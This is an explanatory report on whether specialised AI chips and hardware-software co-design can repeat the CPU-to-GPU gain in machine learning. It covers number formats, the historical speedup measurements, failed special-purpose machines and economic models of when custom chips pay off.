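# Specialised AI hardware: whether it repeats the shift from CPUs to GPUs, and whether hardware-software co-design can produce step changes

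## What specialised hardware and co-design are, and what would count as a step change

Specialised AI hardware is designed for the calculations used in machine learning, even if that means it does other work badly or not at all. Leading examples are Nvidia's data-centre chips, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Machine learning became much faster and cheaper when it moved from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, and some researchers expect a second gain of that kind from chips built only for AI. Another hoped-for source of gains is co-design, which means choosing the model, software and hardware together so that each can be adapted to the others.

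### What designers spend transistors on

A CPU (central processing unit) runs any program. Its designers optimise it for a few streams of instructions whose next step is hard to predict, which leaves less silicon for computing. In one core of a Skylake CPU, cache (fast memory for recently used data) takes up 33% of the silicon, control logic 30%, and the circuits that compute only 21%, according to a January 2026 lecture by the computer architect John Hennessy of Stanford University.

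A GPU (graphics processing unit) reverses those priorities. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to GPU programming, a CPU runs a few tens of instruction streams at once, each as fast as possible, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly, for a much greater total throughput. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that a typical GPU has about a third of a CPU's clock speed but performs roughly 100 times as many calculations per tick. It remains programmable, so the same chip can render a game or simulate a fluid. Since 2017 Nvidia's GPUs have also included tensor cores, which multiply small matrices with a single instruction, so new AI chips have to compete with GPUs that are already partly specialised for AI.

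An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip for one narrow task or customer, such as Google's TPU. "Accelerator" covers both GPUs and AI ASICs. On the second-generation TPU, by Hennessy's figures, memory takes 44% of the silicon, computing 39%, interfaces 15% and control 2%. Compared with a CPU core, control has almost vanished, but the share for computing has not even doubled. The comparison is rough because it sets one core against a whole chip, but it suggests that reassigning silicon from control to arithmetic cannot by itself explain a gain of ten or a hundred times. Most of such a gain has to come from simpler circuits and fewer instructions for each calculation.

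### The work these chips do

Specialised hardware is worthwhile only if much of the work is the same, as it is in AI. A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products. For many inputs at once, this is a matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications on two million numbers, so the chip can use each number a thousand times after fetching it. The order of the work is also known in advance. Large matrix multiplications in neural networks have all four properties that *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* lists as making a calculation suitable for specialised hardware: they run in parallel, are regular, need few memory accesses per calculation, and tolerate low precision.

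Matrix multiplications also make up nearly all of the arithmetic. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, profiled the training of BERT, an early language model, and found that they accounted for 99.8% of the operations. *ForgeTrain* (2026) reaches a similar result for a recent language model, where effectively all of the arithmetic is in matrix multiplications and the core of attention (the step that relates each word to the others, itself mostly matrix multiplication). But in the BERT measurements, the remaining 0.2% of the operations took 39% of the running time, because those steps spend most of their time moving data.

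Training sets a model's weights by showing it examples and correcting its errors. Inference is the use of the finished model. For a language model, inference has two phases. In prefill the chip reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that training and prefill multiply a matrix by a matrix, with thousands of tokens sharing each weight, whereas decode for a single user multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers. Each new token then requires reading all the weights again, so the speed of decode usually depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Operators reduce this problem by increasing the batch size, the number of requests that the chip processes together, so that one reading of the weights serves many users. A larger batch raises the arithmetic intensity, which is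 the number of calculations per byte fetched.

A model's weights have to be stored in memory. SRAM is memory on the processor chip, very fast but small. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, slower but far larger. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the newest generation of HBM at up to 64 gibibytes and about two terabytes per second for each stack. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the size of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights at 140 gigabytes. Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied on SRAM alone, and both later had to add external memory.

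The number format sets how many bits each value takes. FP32 uses 32, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

### Why designers turned to specialisation

For decades few people needed special chips, because ordinary ones improved so quickly. Moore's law was the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors also needed proportionally less power, so designers could pack in more of them and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. Dennard scaling ended in 2004 or 2005, and Moore's law has slowed since. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that CPU improvement fell from 48% a year at its peak to 8% a year between 2008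 and 2013. Over a decade, the first rate yields a 50-fold gain and the second a doubling. When CPUs were improving by 48% a year, anyone who spent years on a special chip risked watching the next ordinary CPU catch up. That risk mostly disappeared at 8%, and specialisation became one of the few ways left to achieve a large gain.

### Co-design in one example

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 means the chip reads a quarter as many bytes of weights from memory. Whether the model then runs four times as fast depends on the chip and the model.

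*FIGFLEX* (Tahmasebi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs have no circuit that multiplies a low-bit integer weight by a 16-bit value, so they expand the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. Low-bit weights therefore reduce memory traffic but not arithmetic. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights made decoding 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast with one request at a time. With 256 requests together, when arithmetic is the bottleneck, the model Gemma 3 12B ran 1.02 times as fast, which is almost no gain. Better software can keep the speedup going at larger batch sizes, but it doesn't remove the limit. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes a finely tuned routine, Marlin, that stays close to the ideal fourfold speedup up to batches of 16 to 32 and then reaches the same limit.

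Nvidia's Blackwell generation multiplies 4-bit numbers directly, provided that both operands are in 4 bits. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports a test on one Blackwell B200 running a model with 70 billion weights. At large batch sizes, the 4-bit version produced 2.2 times as many tokens per second as the 16-bit version. At small batch sizes, the same routines gave little or no improvement. The 4-bit circuit therefore helps at large batch sizes, where 4-bit storage alone does not, though the gain is well short of fourfold.

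The model must also remain accurate after its weights are rounded. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, every weight must take one of 15 values (zero, or plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6), which the chip multiplies by a scale factor shared by 16 neighbouring weights. *BiLoCo* (2026) points out that a few large weights in a block force a coarse scale on all the others. Storing the shared scales also raises the total to about 4.5 bits per weight. Chen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4*, found that NVFP4 leaves models measurably worse at predicting text than their 16-bit originals. Choosing a different 4-bit format for each block of 16 would help, but Blackwell's multiply instructions cannot switch formats that often. They therefore used an optimisation procedure to choose between two formats for larger tiles, which the chip can handle. Across six models,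 this closed 42.5% of the gap on average and slowed the matrix multiplications by about 2%. This method adapts the software to an existing chip, while full co-design would also allow changes to the next chip.

### A yardstick for step changes

Whether a gain of 2.2 times is large depends on how fast chips were already improving. A step change is a gain that arrives within about one hardware generation and equals many years of the earlier trend. The number of years a gain equals is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor.

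*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that the energy efficiency of the company's chips rose 1,250-fold over 12 years, or about 1.8-fold a year. At that trend rate, a 10-fold gain takes about 4 years, a 100-fold gain about 8 and a 1,000-fold gain about 12. The 2.2-fold gain from 4-bit arithmetic, if read as an efficiency gain, equals about 16 months of the trend.

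AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, offers one threshold for "many" years of progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump a moderate discontinuity if it delivers 10 to 100 years of earlier progress at once, and a large one above that. Ten years of Dally's trend is a factor of roughly 380, but the required gain is higher because AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the time since the previous data point. A chip that arrived two years after its predecessor with a 380-fold gain would count as only eight years of progress, and it would need a gain of about 1,250-fold to count as ten. A large discontinuity would take a factor of about 10 to the power of 26, which is unrealistic. Because the field already moves quickly, a 100-fold gain would fail this test even though it would upend the industry,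 so the number of years is more informative than whether a chip passes.

AI Impacts' evidence is also a reason to keep expectations modest. The group deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and found a jump equal to at least ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 it studied. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes such jumps as rare in technology generally.

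The answer also moves with the choice of trend. Part of Dally's 1.8-fold comes from ever smaller number formats. With the format fixed at 16 bits, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the rate in its title, and Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds 36% a year for speed per chip. Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 has raw speed per chip growing 1.6-fold a year, and computation per dollar doubling every two and a half years. The same gain is worth very different amounts on these scales:

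| Trend | Yearly factor | A 10-fold gain, in years of trend | Gain equal to ten years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, formats shrinking | 1.81 | 3.9 | about 380-fold |
| Raw speed per chip | 1.6 | 4.9 | about 110-fold |
| Efficiency at 16 bits | 1.4 | 6.8 | about 29-fold |
| Speed per chip at 16 bits | 1.36 | 7.5 | about 22-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.32 | 8.3 | 16-fold |

If a new chip performs better because it uses fewer bits per number, it belongs in the first row, but if it performs better with the number format unchanged, the more generous comparison is appropriate.

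### A jump in level and a faster rate

A step change can be a single jump, after which progress continues at the old pace, or a lasting rise in the pace. People who hope for a step change often confuse the two. If one invention made chips 10 times as efficient overnight, and another raised the yearly improvement in efficiency from a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, the two would be level after seven years. After fourteen, the second would be ahead by a factor of 10.

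A jump has sometimes come with a faster rate of progress. AI Impacts records a jump in 1987 in the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The rate then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. But a jump does not guarantee a faster rate. With smaller number formats, each halving of the bits gave a one-time gain, and a series of these gains looked like a steady trend. Epoch AI now sees little or no room to go below 4 bits. Hennessy, speaking of specialised chips in general, judged the easy gains "largely harvested". If that is right, designers need new sources of improvement just to keep the old pace.

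### Per chip, per joule, per dollar, per useful output

The size of a gain also depends on what is measured. Dally says the speed of a single Nvidia chip rose 5,000-fold over the 12 years in which efficiency rose 1,250-fold. The remaining factor of four came from using more electrical power. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 and did 17 times as much computation per dollar, which makes it about 100 times as fast per chip. For a buyer, the 17-fold gain per dollar is the more relevant figure. The choice of measure matters for other technologies too. AI Impacts counts nuclear weapons as a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy per weight of explosive, but found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

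Users want finished answers of a given quality within a reasonable time, and none of these measures quite matches that. Peak arithmetic is a poor guide to it. Ma and Patterson warn that a giant chip with a high peak rate may not be fast at decode, because memory and the links between chips may slow it down. Rounding can also lower the quality of the answers, which would make some of the extra tokens worth less.

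The first question is whether chips built only for AI can improve on today's GPUs by as much as GPUs improved on CPUs, measured in useful output per joule or per dollar. The second is whether co-design can, more than once, deliver as much improvement in a single hardware generation as the trend would bring in many years.

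## The historical record: how machine learning moved from CPUs to GPUs

GPUs were designed for video games, and game sales paid for their development. Researchers later noticed that GPUs also suited the arithmetic used to train neural networks. Between 2005 and 2010, they reported speedups of 3 to 156 times over CPUs. Much of that range reflects which CPU programs they chose for comparison, so judging whether new hardware could bring a shift of the same size requires first working out how large the gain from GPUs was.

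### From triangles to programs

A 3D game builds its scenes from triangles and must calculate a colour for every pixel in them, dozens of times a second. Each pixel's colour can be calculated independently of its neighbours', so a chip can work on many at once. Early PC graphics chips did this with fixed circuits, so a game could adjust the drawing steps but not replace them. Around 2001 manufacturers began to let programmers replace steps with their own short programs, called shaders. A pixel shader runs once for every pixel in a triangle, and its only effect is to set the four numbers that describe that pixel.

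In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a neural network using shaders, which were meant to make surfaces look more natural. They stored lists of numbers as images. To add two lists, they had the graphics card draw a third image in which each pixel was the sum of the matching pixels in the other two. Matrix multiplication was harder because it adds up many products, and a shader could not read the results at other pixels. They therefore multiplied in one drawing pass and summed the products in several more. A two-layer network needed about twenty shaders. Because the connection to the CPU was slow, they kept the weights on the card and sent only training examples over the connection, a thousand at a time.

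GPUs were attractive because they were cheap. A high-end card cost $200 to $500 because gamers bought so many, and each new generation ran the old code faster. The team rejected other popular methods, including support vector machines and decision trees, because they needed to access memory too often. Neural networks suited the chip, the kind of accident Sara Hooker later called a hardware lottery.

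The gains from training on graphics cards were small. Training on a GeForce 6800 Ultra was up to 3.3 times as fast as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's tuned maths library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the graphics card was only 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium with the library. On the smallest network, the Pentium with the library was faster. A rival card from ATI ran 7 times as fast as the Pentium without the library, but it calculated in 24 bits instead of 32, and the trained network made about twice as many errors.

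Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, found much the same with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Tuned CPU code gave a speedup of 2.4 to 3.0 times, and the GPU gave 3.1 to 4.1 times. Their more lasting contribution was to rearrange each convolution into one large matrix multiplication. Chip makers already tuned that routine, called GEMM, for scientific computing. Warden (2015), in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, reports that in a well-known image network, the layers built on GEMM took 95% of the running time on a GPU and 89% on a CPU. A new chip that ran GEMM fast could therefore run most of a neural network well.

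### CUDA and the large speedups

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a C-like language for programming its GPUs. Until then, programmers had to translate every algorithm into graphics operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). Buck, one of the three who had trained a network with shaders, had moved to Nvidia and led the work on CUDA.

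The reported speedups then jumped. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, measured GPU convolutions running 125 to 156 times as fast as on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke, in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, also reported a speedup of two orders of magnitude.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared a GTX 280 graphics card with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU for training layers of deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled data. The GPU was 13 times as fast on the smallest layer and 73 times as fast on the largest, which had 45 million weights. A million training examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU. The GPU made it practical to train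 much larger networks of this type than those in earlier papers, which had at most about 4 million weights.

Cireşan and colleagues provided the clearest case of hardware reviving an old method. They used decades-old methods to train a plain network on constantly distorted images of handwritten digits. The network had 12 million weights and, after 114 hours of training on a GTX 280 GPU, misclassified 0.35% of the test digits. The previous record, set by more elaborate methods, was 0.39%. They reported that the GPU was 40 times as fast as a quad-core CPU. At that rate, the same training would have taken about six months on the CPU.

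In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million parameters on 1.3 million photographs, using two GTX 580 gaming cards for five to six days. It beat the previous best results by a wide margin. Others were trying to reach the same scale with CPUs. A Google project spread deep learning over 16,000 processor cores, according to Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls the two routes "scaling out" across many machines and "scaling up" with GPUs, and notes that each had its own engineering problems. The GPU route was open to almost any academic group because it only required buying two graphics cards, while few groups could borrow 16,000 cores.

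### How much of the gain was the chip

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, tested claims of large GPU speedups by tuning the code for both kinds of chip. They ran 14 calculations common in demanding software on a GTX 280 GPU and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. It was 3.9 times as fast in matrix multiplication and 2.8 times as fast in convolution, the two calculations that matter most for neural networks. The largest difference was in collision detection, where the GPU was 14.9 times as fast because a circuit meant for graphics textures could do much of the computation. The CPU was faster in sorting and in one physics calculation.

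| Source | Chips | Work | GPU's reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra, Pentium 4 | Training a two-layer network | up to 3.3 (1.5 over tuned CPU code) |
| Krizhevsky | Nvidia GPU, Core 2 Duo | Convolution | 125 to 156 |
| Raina and colleagues | GTX 280, dual-core CPU | Training deep belief network layers | 13 to 73 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | GTX 280, Core 2 Quad | Training a plain network | 40 |
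| Lee and colleagues | GTX 280, Core i7-960 | Matrix multiplication | 3.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | GTX 280, Core i7-960 | Convolution | 2.8 |

All of Lee's team worked at Intel, which sold CPUs and so had an interest in the answer. A blogger writing as mrb objected that they had compared a recent CPU with a two-year-old graphics card that was two generations behind. That is a fair criticism of their estimate of the GPU's lead in 2010, but it doesn't explain the gap between the studies' results, because Raina's and Cireşan's teams used the same card. The different CPUs don't explain much of the gap either, since the Core i7 had about twice the peak speed of Raina's dual-core chip.

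The specifications also support Intel's side. The GTX 280 had three to six times the CPU's usable peak arithmetic and 4.7 times its memory bandwidth. With those margins, a GPU can be 100 times as fast only if it has a special circuit for the job or the CPU program wastes most of the CPU's capacity. The GTX 280 also had twice as many transistors as the CPU, so per transistor it was only about 1.9 times as fast at matrix multiplication.

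Krizhevsky's timings show how such waste arises. The GPU applied 64 filters to 128 images in 13 milliseconds, or about 240 billion operations a second. It was 125 times faster than the CPU, which therefore managed about 2 billion. A Core 2 Duo at that clock speed could in principle manage 38 billion, if a program used both cores and the instructions that handle four numbers at a time. The CPU program therefore reached about 5% of the chip's peak speed. A perfect program would have cut the GPU's lead to a factor of about 6, and a good one to perhaps 10.

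Raina's comparison is harder to dismiss, because the CPU ran one of the fastest maths libraries available and the GPU's times included moving the data. But most of the rise in speedup from 16 to 68 between the second and third layer sizes came from the CPU slowing down. The number of weights grew 8.8-fold. The GPU's running time grew 7.5-fold, about as expected, while the CPU's grew 31-fold. If the CPU's running time had grown in proportion to the number of weights, the speedup on the larger layer would have been about 19.

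Lee's team may even have overstated the GPU's advantage, since they left out the time it takes to copy data to the card. Copying could take far longer than the computation. Raina's team found that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which the multiplication itself took 0.5%. Training avoids most of this delay by keeping the weights on the card, but many other programs could not. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, discussed Intel's study alongside one from Georgia Tech titled *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*.

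Nvidia pointed to the age of the card, but it had a better reply about programming effort. Tom's Hardware, in *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs*, quoted its spokesman Andy Keane as saying that the real myth was that multi-core CPUs are easy for any developer to use well. Cireşan's team had considered the CPU's vector instructions, but judged their maximum speedup of four times "not enough". They also thought it hard to spread the training across cores. A researcher with a few weeks for programming got the gain that the early papers reported, regardless of what Intel's engineers could achieve on a CPU. GPU code was also hard to write, and Krizhevsky's report is largely about how to lay out data so that threads do not interfere with each other.

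In 2010, then, switching to a GPU could speed up a researcher's work by a factor of 10 or more, but the chip itself accounted for a factor of perhaps 4 on matrix multiplication. Only the chip's share is a guide to what new hardware might add today. Programmers have spent more than fifteen years tuning neural networks for GPUs, so a new AI chip will rarely be compared with code that uses only 5% of a GPU's capacity. The new chip may even be at a disadvantage because its own software is less mature.

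A factor of 3.9 was still a large step by the standards of the time. It equals almost 18 years of CPU progress at the 2008 to 2013 rate of 8% a year, but only three and a half years at the peak rate of 48%. The comparison is rough, because those rates measure performance per dollar, while the 3.9 is a difference in speed between two chips. Still, it shows that the step was large in great part because CPU progress had slowed, and that the same speedup would have mattered much less in 1995.

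### Round the wheel

Graphics hardware has long drifted between special and general designs. In *On the design of display processors*, Myer and Sutherland (1968) set out to build a simple processor to draw on a screen, but kept adding commands until it resembled a full computer. They then felt compelled to attach a second, subsidiary processor, which began to grow as well. They called this the "wheel of reincarnation" and admitted they had long been trapped on it (quoted in Crawshaw, 2015). Tsugio Makimoto, a Japanese semiconductor executive, later described a similar swing across the whole chip industry between standard and custom products, with a turn about every ten years. Neither idea is a basis for predicting how much performance a turn should bring.

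GPUs made the first half of the turn when fixed drawing circuits gave way to shaders and then to CUDA. The second half began when Nvidia added circuits for AI. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, traces the steps through the company's peak speeds for running neural networks:

- The K20X of 2012 reached 3.9 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers.
- The P100 of 2016 handled 16-bit numbers and reached 21 trillion.
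- The V100 of 2017 introduced tensor cores and reached 125 trillion.
- The Quadro RTX 8000 gave tensor cores 8-bit integers, for 261 trillion.
- The A100 of 2020 could skip some multiplications by zero, for 1,248 trillion.
- The H100 of 2022 added 8-bit floating-point numbers and reached 4,000 trillion.

That is a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, although the figures use different number formats, and the last two include multiplications that the chip skips.

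Tensor cores helped because they do many multiply-and-adds with one instruction, and a processor spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction and collecting the numbers for it. By Dally's figures, this overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic for a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add, but 22% of it for a tensor-core instruction. Nvidia also improved the links between chips, since large models no longer fit on one. Dally estimated that a single copy of GPT-4's weights filled 20 GPUs. Each H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with others, in groups of up to 256.

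The new special-purpose processor was thus built into the GPU, which could still run every existing CUDA program. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, argues that the GPU's thousands of threads remain an unnecessary burden for neural networks and that Google's TPU is more efficient without them. This is probably partly right. But if instruction overhead is down to 22% of the energy used for arithmetic, removing all of it would save less than a fifth of the energy of a tensor-core operation. Bigger savings would have to come from other changes, such as to memory or the way the chip schedules its work.

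The original jump in speed therefore mattered less than the faster progress that followed. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* cites an estimate by Nvidia that in 2017 a GPU ran the 2012 photograph network at least 35 times as fast as a CPU. Nvidia sells GPUs, and the CPU code may have been poor. Even allowing generously for both, the GPU's lead had probably grown well beyond the factor of 3 or 4 that Intel found in 2010.

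### The machines that failed

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard opened their 2005 paper by warning that dedicated machine-learning hardware "most often ends up in disaster". It was typically expensive, unreliable and poorly documented, lacked software libraries, and became obsolete within a few years. One of the three had seen several such projects fail, with analogue chips, reprogrammable chips and parallel computers, and better-known machines had also failed.

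Lisp machines were workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research in the 1980s. Companies such as Symbolics built them with circuits that checked data types and helped reclaim unused memory while a program ran. By the end of the decade, ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money. Lisp machines failed mainly because CPUs improved so quickly, although demand for the rule-based AI programs they ran was also falling.

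The Connection Machine, which Thinking Machines built from the mid-1980s, is a closer relative of the GPU. It had up to 65,536 very simple processors, all carrying out the same instruction on different data, an approach called SIMD. Its buyers were mainly laboratories and government agencies, too few to pay for custom processors that could keep pace with mass-produced ones. The company switched to standard microprocessors for its 1991 model and filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Fast-improving CPUs made its custom processors uncompetitive, but the small market looks like the root cause. GPUs sold in much larger numbers because gamers bought them, and Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that graphics "has brought SIMD computing to the masses".

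Several companies sold neural-network chips around 1990, including Intel, with the analogue ETANN, and Adaptive Solutions, with the digital CNAPS. Cireşan and colleagues recall that digit recognition then shifted towards support vector machines, for which such chips were of little use. This shrank an already small market. Fast-improving CPUs would probably have overtaken these chips anyway, but a growing field might at least have paid for a second generation.

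### What made the shift possible, and what could hold again

The GPU succeeded where these machines failed because four conditions held at once: the workload was large and parallel, CPU performance had stalled, a mass market was already paying for the chip, and there was a practical way to program it.

| Condition | GPUs, about 2007 | Lisp machines | Connection Machine | Early neural chips | A chip beyond GPUs |
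|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large parallel workload | Yes, and growing | No | Yes, with few users | Shrinking | Yes |
| Stalled incumbent | Yes | No | No | No | Not yet |
| Mass market already paying | Yes, from games | No | No | No | Yes, from AI itself |
| Programmability | Good from 2007 | Good, for Lisp | Fair | Limited | Behind CUDA |

Four past cases are too few to prove that a new chip needs all four conditions. Bitcoin miners didn't need programmability because their calculation never changes, so they moved from GPUs to ASICs that can do almost nothing else. AI computation is only partly fixed. Neural networks have relied on matrix multiplication since 2006, but the rest of their design has kept changing, and a chip that fits today's models too closely could fail as the chips of 1990 did.

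Both the workload and the market now favour specialised chips more strongly than they favoured GPUs in 2007. Neural networks once had to use chips whose development was funded by video games, but AI is now a large enough business to fund its own. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* lists Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba among the first to invest in specialised processors. A company that designs chips for its own data centres doesn't need a mass market of outside buyers if it uses enough of the chips to recover the design cost.

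Programmability mostly favours the incumbent, which is now the GPU. When CUDA arrived in 2007, it made programming easier for people who were already using GPUs, whereas anyone who leaves GPUs today gives up mature libraries and years of tuned code. This is a much smaller obstacle for a company like Google, which can pay engineers to rewrite the few models it runs most, than for a small university group.

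GPUs overtook CPUs that had stalled, whereas specialised AI chips must compete with GPUs that are still improving. When GPUs took over, a 3.9-fold lead equalled more than a decade of progress in ordinary CPUs. Against GPUs whose efficiency grows 1.4-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the same lead lasts two to four years, and designing a chip takes much of that time. GPUs may well slow down too, since number formats have little room left to shrink. But when CPUs ran out of ways to speed up a single stream of instructions, the supply of transistors was still growing, and GPUs could use them. An AI chip that relies on the same factories and number formats as a GPU would slow down along with it, unless its designers have some other source of improvement.

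## Economic models of when a specialised chip pays

A company that designs its own chip pays much of the cost before the first one works, while the chips it could have bought instead keep improving. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth modelled this trade-off in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, published as a working paper in 2018 and a journal article in 2021. They compared specialised chips with CPUs. Replacing the CPU with the GPU in their model gives a rough estimate of how good a new AI chip has to be to be worth designing.

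### A constant chip against an improving one

Suppose a specialised chip is faster than a CPU but costs more. For the same money, a buyer could get a series of CPUs, each faster than the last. Let T be the number of years that this series would last. Over those years the specialised chip's performance, P_s, stays constant, while the CPU's starts at P_u and grows at a continuous rate r, the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement. The specialised chip is the better buy if it does more work in total, which is true when

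P_s / P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The right-hand side is the CPU's average performance over the period, as a multiple of its starting performance.

The number of chips built determines T because every specialised chip carries a share of the non-recurring engineering cost, the one-time cost of designing it and preparing its manufacture. In a small production run each chip is expensive, so the same money buys a longer series of CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth put the one-time cost at $30 million, the manufacturing cost at $50 a chip and the life of a CPU at four years. They assumed that a CPU carries another $50 in fixed costs, for a total of $100. If a company builds 100,000 specialised chips, each costs $350, as much as 3.5 CPUs, so T is 14 years.

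They then calculated the smallest production run that would pay, using the CPU's fastest and slowest rates of improvement in performance per dollar:

| Speed-up over the CPU | CPUs improving 48% a year (2000–2004) | CPUs improving 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10-fold | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

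In the early 2000s, building a specialised chip for a market of about 83,000 units was worthwhile only if it gave a 100-fold speed-up. A decade later, a 2-fold speed-up was enough.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the figures in the right-hand column are too low, because they imply that chips stay in use for an implausibly long time. In a run of 15,000, each chip costs $2,050, as much as 20 CPUs, so T is 82 years. The 2-fold chip in a run of 81,000 has to stay in use for almost 17 years. Neural networks can also run on many processors in parallel, so an AI buyer could use all 20 CPUs at once instead of one after another. On that comparison, a chip with a 2-fold speed-up pays only if it costs no more than two CPUs. With the same inputs, that requires a run of 200,000 chips, however fast CPUs improve.

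Moving software to a new chip adds to the cost of switching. At the $11 a line that Thompson and Spanuth assume, moving a 100,000-line program costs about $1 million, and moving Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. The same expense later discourages people from moving back. Difficulty of programming was also one reason IBM, Sony and Toshiba discontinued their Cell processor line in 2009, three years after the chip found its first major use in the PlayStation 3.

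### The cycle that paid for general-purpose chips

In 1969 the calculator maker Busicom asked Intel for a specialised chip. Intel instead built a general processor that could be programmed to act as a calculator, which it could also sell to other customers. Sales funded a better chip, which attracted new kinds of users, whose purchases funded the next one. Economists call a product with such broad uses and this cycle of improvement and adoption a general-purpose technology.

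Electric motors went from general-purpose to specialised, the opposite of computers. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of a typical household's monthly income, so Hamilton Beach sold an $11.50 "home motor" that could drive several appliances. Motors never improved fast enough for one cheap model to suit both a fan and a blender, and each appliance ended up with its own. Thompson and Spanuth think the rate of improvement is the main reason for the difference between computers and motors.

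The cycle can also run backwards. When CPUs improve slowly, people replace them less often, and those who can switch to specialised chips do so. Sales then grow too slowly to cover the rising cost of factories, which slows progress further. By 2017 a leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion. That cost had risen 11% a year for 25 years, while the chip market had grown only 5% a year. The number of companies with such a factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2016. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if these trends continued, the market would support only one such company by sometime between 2026 and 2032.

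The prediction that chipmaking would become concentrated was roughly right. TSMC of Taiwan now makes most cutting-edge chips, with Samsung and Intel some way behind, according to Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026). Factories have also become much more expensive, as predicted: TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* gives four times the predicted figure. But the money hasn't run out, because it now comes from AI. Axios reports that Nvidia has suggested its revenue for 2025 to 2027 will total $1 trillion. That is about $333 billion a year, close to the $343 billion that the whole chip industry took in during 2016. The cycle that once paid for better CPUs now pays for better AI chips, and GPUs get the largest share, so a challenger faces an incumbent with plenty of money to keep improving.

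### The GPU as the incumbent

Take a specialised chip that costs the same as a GPU and stays in use for four years. Four years is a reasonable life for frontier work, since Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. If GPUs improve by a factor g each year, the specialised chip needs an initial lead of

(g^T − 1) / (T ln g)

This is the earlier formula with r written as ln g. For g = 1.81 and T = 4, the numerator is 9.73 and the denominator is 2.37, so the chip needs to start 4.1 times ahead. The table gives the required lead for other trends and shorter chip lifetimes.

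| Incumbent's yearly improvement | One year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (CPUs, 2008–2013) | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 32% (AI chips, per dollar) | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| 40% (AI chips, efficiency at 16 bits) | 1.19 | 1.43 | 2.11 |
| 48% (CPUs, 2000–2004) | 1.22 | 1.52 | 2.42 |
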